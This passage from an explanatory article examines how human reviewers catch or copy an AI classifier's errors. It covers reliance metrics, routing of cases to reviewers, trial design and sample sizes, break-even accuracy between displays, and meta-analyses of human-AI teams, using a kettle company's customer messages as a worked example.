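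The effects may also depend on the reviewer's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, forced engagement reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong choices from 77% to 57% among people with a high need for cognition. Among those with a low need, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found a different pattern when they reanalysed 133 decisions from two experiments on loan approval and job applications. In all of these decisions, the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. Some participants saw how each detail of the application had affected the prediction, while others saw a more general description of the AI's rules. Compared with the general description, the detailed explanation reduced copying of the wrong answer from about 28% to 11% among people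 with a low need for cognition, but raised it from 17% to about 24% among those with a high need for cognition.

Cau and Spano suggest that the second group thought harder about the explanation and persuaded themselves to accept it. But the evidence is modest (*p* = 0.041), and the coefficients in their statistical model imply copying rates of 62% to 81% for the job applications, far above the percentages they report. This is too weak to justify giving reviewers different screens based on personality.

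### Showing two possible answers

A tool can also show the classifier's two most probable answers, so that the reviewer has an alternative to consider. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered with low confidence. Some questions involved specialist knowledge, long documents or signs of deception. Participants saw the model's top two answers, each with a short explanation.

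People were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two answers, while the model alone was right 37.7% of the time. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 percentage points. Where the model's main answer was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.213).

Xu and colleagues found that people tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. Offering people the right alternative is therefore often not enough, as in the bird experiment with five probable species. Showing the two answers in random order, without saying which one the model ranked higher, might reduce this tendency, but Xu and colleagues did not test that in their experiment.

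### Which cases to send to a reviewer

Routing is the choice of which cases go to a person. A tool that retrieves labelled examples has three useful warning signs:

- **Distant neighbours:** even the nearest stored case is far away, so the input may be unlike anything in the archive.
- **Disagreeing labels:** the nearest cases have different labels from each other or from the classifier's answer.
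- **Low confidence:** the classifier gives its own answer a low probability.

These signs miss errors on familiar-looking inputs, as the distance thresholds in the FEVER system did. Confidence can also be a poor guide. Xu and colleagues compared answers from GPT-5-mini and people on 952 questions and used both sides' confidence to choose which answer to keep. The best rules were right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the rules rarely identified those questions. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

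The participants were not experts, so specialist reviewers might have added more. But even excellent reviewers can't correct a case they never receive.

Suppose the kettle company gets 1,000 messages a week and can afford to review 200. The classifier chooses between "safety hazard" and "ordinary complaint" and is wrong on 100 messages. The company sorts the messages by the first warning sign that applies:

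| Group | Messages | Classifier errors | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant neighbours | 60 | 20 | Yes |
| Near neighbours with disagreeing labels | 80 | 28 | Yes |
| Near neighbours that agree, low confidence | 60 | 12 | Yes |
| Near neighbours that agree, high confidence | 800 | 40 | No |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **200 reviewed** |

The reviewers receive 60 of the 100 errors. If they override 60% of these errors and 10% of the correct answers they see, they fix 36 errors and introduce 14 new ones, which raises the number of correct labels from 900 to 922.

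If the company instead picked 200 messages at random, the reviewers would receive only about 20 errors. They would correct 12 of them but introduce 18 new errors, leaving 894 correct labels. The same reviewers would do more harm than good because they would see too many right answers for each wrong one.

Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the last 40 errors would remain, and the company would end up with 960 correct labels. The hot handle message could easily be among the 40. If its nearest neighbours are the complaints about the stiff lid and the short handle, and the classifier is confident, none of the three signs will flag it.

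Sending some of these messages to a person would help only a little if the screen stayed the same, because the reviewer would see a confident answer and two examples that support it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people caught few errors when the classifier had been right on both neighbouring examples. For messages in this group, the company could hide the classifier's answer and show the nearest example for each label. It could also search for examples with a separate embedding.

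The company could also reserve 40 of its 200 reviews for a random sample of the 800 unflagged messages. The sample would contain about two errors, compared with about eight in 40 low-confidence messages, but it would help the company estimate how many errors its warning signs miss. One week's sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but after 25 weeks the company would have checked 1,000 unflagged messages and found about 50 errors, if the reviewers recognised them all.

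## Testing whether the examples help

The results of the published experiments conflict too much for the kettle company to predict from them which display would suit its messages and staff. To find out, it would have to run a trial in which reviewers label old messages whose correct labels the company already knows.

### Comparison groups

A screen with retrieved examples usually adds two things at once, the examples and the classifier's answer. Separating their effects takes four groups:

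| Group | Classifier's answer | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Hidden | Hidden |
| Answer only | Shown | Hidden |
| Examples only | Hidden | Shown |
| Both | Shown | Shown |

Comparing the "both" group with the "answer only" group measures the effect of adding examples when reviewers already see an answer. Chen and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they had no answer-only group. Casolin and colleagues also suggest a control with uninformative explanations. In this trial, the control could be a fifth group that sees the answer beside two messages picked at random from the archive. If that group did as well as the "both" group, the choice of examples would not matter.

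Every group should judge the same messages, and no reviewer should judge a message twice. The company should also score the classifier alone on those messages, and report each group's results separately for messages the classifier got right and messages it got wrong.

RAIR and RSR require reviewers' first decisions, but if reviewers will see everything at once in their daily work, a trial that makes them decide first tests a different procedure. The company could instead collect unaided decisions in an earlier round with similar messages, or use the no-AI group's accuracy as the baseline. That baseline gives an average for each message but not a RAIR or RSR for each person.

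The test participants should be the people who will do the job. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, and that seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one. Crowd workers don't know the company's rule about bare hands, and they don't have forty more messages waiting for review.

### How many wrong answers the trial needs

Suppose reviewers override 40% of wrong answers with the answer alone, and the company hopes that examples will raise this to 55%. The usual formula for the number of decisions needed in each group is

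7.84 × [*a* × (1 − *a*) + *b* × (1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²,

where *a* and *b* are the two rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With 40% and 55%, each group has to make about 170 decisions on wrong answers. For comparison, Si and colleagues had about 70 per display.

Even 170 is too few if each reviewer makes several of the decisions, because some reviewers miss more errors than others. If each reviewer judges ten wrong answers and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 323, or 33 reviewers in each group. A company with fewer staff could have each person use all four displays in random order, with different messages for each.

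If a classifier is right 95% of the time, each group needs about 6,500 ordinary messages to get 323 wrong answers. If half the messages in the trial have wrong answers, each group needs only 646. Researchers therefore usually include far more errors than the classifier normally makes.

### The accuracy at which two displays tie

For each display, let *R* be the share of final decisions that are correct when the classifier is right, and *W* the share that are correct when it is wrong. If the classifier's accuracy is *p*, the display's overall accuracy is

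*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Suppose display 1 does better on right answers and display 2 on wrong ones. They tie when the first advantage, weighted by how often it applies, equals the second:

*p* × (*R*₁ − *R*₂) = (1 − *p*) × (*W*₂ − *W*₁).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*W*₂ − *W*₁) ÷ [(*R*₁ − *R*₂) + (*W*₂ − *W*₁)].

For the written explanations tested by Si and colleagues, *R* was 87% and *W* was 35%. For the passages, *R* was 79% and *W* was 54%. Explanations were therefore 8 points higher on *R* and 19 points lower on *W*, so the two averages are equal at an accuracy of 0.19 ÷ (0.08 + 0.19), or about 70%. Passages give the higher average below that accuracy, and explanations give the higher average above it.

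This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing an error is *c* times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the advantage on wrong answers is multiplied by *c*. With *c* = 5, the tie moves to 0.95 ÷ (0.08 + 0.95), or about 92%.

The company could also skip the review and use the classifier's answers as they are. That amounts to a display with an *R* of 100% and a *W* of 0%. Adding it to the comparison changes the picture:

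| Cost of a missed error (*c*) | Passages are best | Explanations are best | No review is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 70.4% | 70.4–72.9% | Above 72.9% |
| 5 | Below 92.2% | 92.2–93.1% | Above 93.1% |
| 20 | Below 97.9% | 97.9–98.2% | Above 98.2% |

On these figures, explanations are the best choice only within a narrow range of accuracies. At most of the accuracies where they beat passages, the company would do even better with no review.

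The comparison should use the classifier's accuracy on the messages that reach reviewers. In the earlier routing example, the classifier is right on 90% of all messages but only 70% of the 200 that the company sends for review. On those 200, passages and explanations would do almost equally well if both kinds of mistake were equally serious, and passages would be clearly better if missed errors were more serious.

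The table leaves out the reviewers' time. Reviewers took about 1.5 minutes longer per claim with passages, or 25 hours per 1,000 claims. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, reviewers with passages would catch 19 more errors per 1,000 claims, with about 80 minutes of extra work for each.

The four percentages are also imprecise because each comes from 16 people, and individual accuracy on ChatGPT's errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for explanations and 26 for passages. If the gap on right answers were one standard error larger and the gap on wrong answers one standard error smaller, the point at which the two tie would fall from 70% to 45%. If both shifts were reversed, it would rise to 90%. A company should run this calculation with its own trial results and report a similar range.

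### Frequent errors in trials, rare errors at work

The calculation assumes that *R* and *W* stay the same at every error rate, which may well be false. A better classifier's errors may be harder to spot, as the radiology results suggested. Reviewers may also behave differently once they notice how often the classifier is wrong.

The earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile illustrates the second effect. For a reviewer who expects 2% of answers to be wrong, a check is worth at most 12 seconds. In a trial where half the answers are wrong, the limit rises to five minutes. The same person could read every example carefully in the trial and skip them all in normal work a month later, in which case the trial would overstate how many errors the company's reviewers will catch.

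The income and biography experiment and the one with five probable bird species both had this weakness, because people saw errors much more often than they would in ordinary use.

Reviewers can also learn a rule in a trial with many errors that fails in normal work, where errors are rarer. Suppose the retrieved examples look like a poor match for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In a trial with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 89% of the answers with poorly matching examples are wrong, so overriding all of them works well. If only 2% of answers are wrong in normal work, the examples will match poorly for 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones in every 1,000 messages, so 86% of the overrides would be mistakes.

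People often make this kind of mistake. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied how this neglect interacts with a classifier's own bias. Their 46 participants read lists of symptoms and chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever, first alone and then with a classifier's advice. They had read that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

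Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two classifiers. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. The other was trained on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, so it suggested dengue too often. In ordinary tests, the first was 81.9% accurate and the second 73.2%, but the researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong answers from each.

| | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
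|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the dengue-heavy classifier, people kept more of their correct decisions but rejected most of its good advice. They had mostly stopped following the classifier, but a company that looked only at RSR might conclude that it had made them better at spotting errors.

The advice still influenced participants. With the dengue-heavy classifier, they chose dengue increasingly often as the cases went on, even in the first decisions they made before seeing its advice, while with the balanced classifier they chose it less often over time. First decisions made partway through a trial are therefore not fully unaided, which is a good reason to collect unaided decisions before participants see any of the classifier's answers.

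von Felten and colleagues kept the error rate at 50% throughout, so their experiment doesn't show how people respond to rare errors. It does show that reliance can change sharply when only the pattern of errors differs. If the company plants errors, it should take them from the classifier's real mistakes instead of assigning wrong labels at random.

The company could compare displays in an error-rich trial, then measure the override rate separately in ordinary work. For example, it could add four old messages that the classifier is known to have labeled wrong to each week's 200 reviews. After 25 weeks, it would have 100 tests, enough to estimate an override rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. The estimate would be most useful if the planted messages looked like the rest of the queue.

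### One reviewer, three rates of overreliance

Researchers also disagree about how to score the decisions. Raees and Papangelis describe three approaches in the 22 experiments. Ten experiments took the traditional approach, which looks only at the classifier's answer and the final decision. Another ten used the approach behind RAIR and RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues call appropriateness of reliance. The remaining two used a "dominance" approach, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person. The same sequence of decisions can have three quite different names:

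| First decision | Classifier | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |

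In the third row, a person takes good advice and corrects a mistake, which the dominance approach calls a form of overreliance.

Measures of overreliance differ in name and can also give very different rates for the same cases. In the ten invented cases used to introduce RAIR and RSR, the traditional rate of overreliance was 75%, but the reviewer gave up two of three correct first decisions, a rate of 67%. Raees and Papangelis use another formula, which divides those two decisions by all seven cases in which the reviewer and the classifier initially disagreed, giving 29%.

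Another problem with the last formula is that its denominator includes disagreements in which the classifier was right. If the reviewer's first answer were wrong in ten more cases where the classifier was right, the rate would drop from 29% to 12%, even if the reviewer handled the classifier's wrong answers as before.

Researchers also disagree about how to combine several people's scores. Schemmer and colleagues add up everyone's cases before calculating RAIR and RSR. Casolin and colleagues object that this makes some people count more than others. In their example, A and B each begin with one wrong decision, and the classifier gives both the right answer. A ignores it and B switches, so the pooled RAIR is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If B instead begins with two wrong decisions and switches to the right answer both times, the pooled RAIR rises to 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. The average of their individual scores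 stays at 50%, because A still never switches and B always does.

A weakness of individual scores is that a reviewer with one relevant case counts as much as a reviewer with ten, and a reviewer with none has no score. Casolin and colleagues give reviewers with no relevant cases a score of 50%. If reviewers normally keep 90% of their correct decisions and a fifth of them have no relevant cases, this rule lowers the average to 82%. It could also create a difference between two displays if the group using one display happened to include more reviewers with no relevant cases.

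The pooled figure describes the decisions in the trial, while the average of individual scores describes the typical reviewer. A company may want both. The safest course is to publish, for each reviewer, the number of cases with each combination of first decision, classifier's answer and final decision, so that anyone can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Language models in place of participants

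Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using AI models as participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models that can process text and images. They adapted five published human studies, including the income and biography experiment by Chen and colleagues. They asked each model to act as a participant and checked whether it ranked the kinds of support in the same order as people had.

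In the reliance test, each model judged 416 cases per task under three conditions: no AI, the AI's answer with feature highlighting, and the AI's answer with two labelled examples. On the income task, people had done best with examples, second best with no AI and worst with highlighting. All 14 of the models' rankings correlated positively with this order, but only four matched it exactly.

This result is weak because there were only three conditions to rank. A model that ranked them at random would have a one in six chance of matching the human order perfectly and a one in two chance of getting a correlation of at least 0.5. Nine of the models got exactly 0.5. The human order is also uncertain, because people did almost equally well with no AI and with highlighting.

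The test failed on biographies because the models were already so accurate without help that the examples could add little. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results and warn that other text tasks may have the same problem, which would limit the method's use for customer messages. Models did poorly in a different study, on improving a classifier's training data, where two of them ranked the conditions nearly in reverse.

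Models matched the human order less often when the differences between conditions were small for people, which is when a company choosing between two similar displays most needs help.

The reliance test also had no answer-only condition, and Kenny and colleagues scored overall accuracy without separating right and wrong answers. Even a perfect match between models and people would therefore not have shown that models catch errors when people do. A model also can't skip examples included in its prompt, whereas many people never open them. Models might still help find confusing instructions before a trial begins, and Kenny and colleagues recommend using them to complement tests with people, not replace them.

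### What other human-AI teams achieved

Before paying for a trial, the company could look at the average results of earlier ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
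|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In the studies Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, AI helped people on average, but people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In one study, people were right on 81% of bird photographs, the AI on 73% and the two together on 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

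This supports sending reviewers the messages they are likely to judge better than the classifier, even if the classifier is more accurate overall. It also agrees with the break-even table, where review lowers average accuracy once the classifier is good enough, unless missed errors are harmful.

The overall loss may depend on which experiments are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But the loss reappeared in a newer and almost entirely separate set of experiments, when *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison).

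For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excludes simple classifiers, so it leaves out many of the experiments with labelled examples. It found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is another reason to test a display on real reviewers.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, too. Both analyses average over right and wrong answers, so neither can show whether explanations or examples help people catch errors.

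Feedback may account for some of the conflict. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Explanations were associated with teams that outperformed both the human and the AI working alone when participants learned whether their decisions had been correct, and with teams that did not when participants got no feedback. The evidence is tentative because the original researchers did not assign feedback at random across studies.

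In many trials, researchers deliberately withhold feedback. Casolin and colleagues, for instance, did not show participants their scores until the end, so that participants would not change their opinion of the AI partway through. But staff at the kettle company may learn within days that a message they passed as an ordinary complaint reported a burn hazard, and that could teach them which kinds of examples to distrust. The company could test this by telling half the reviewers in each group the correct label after every message.
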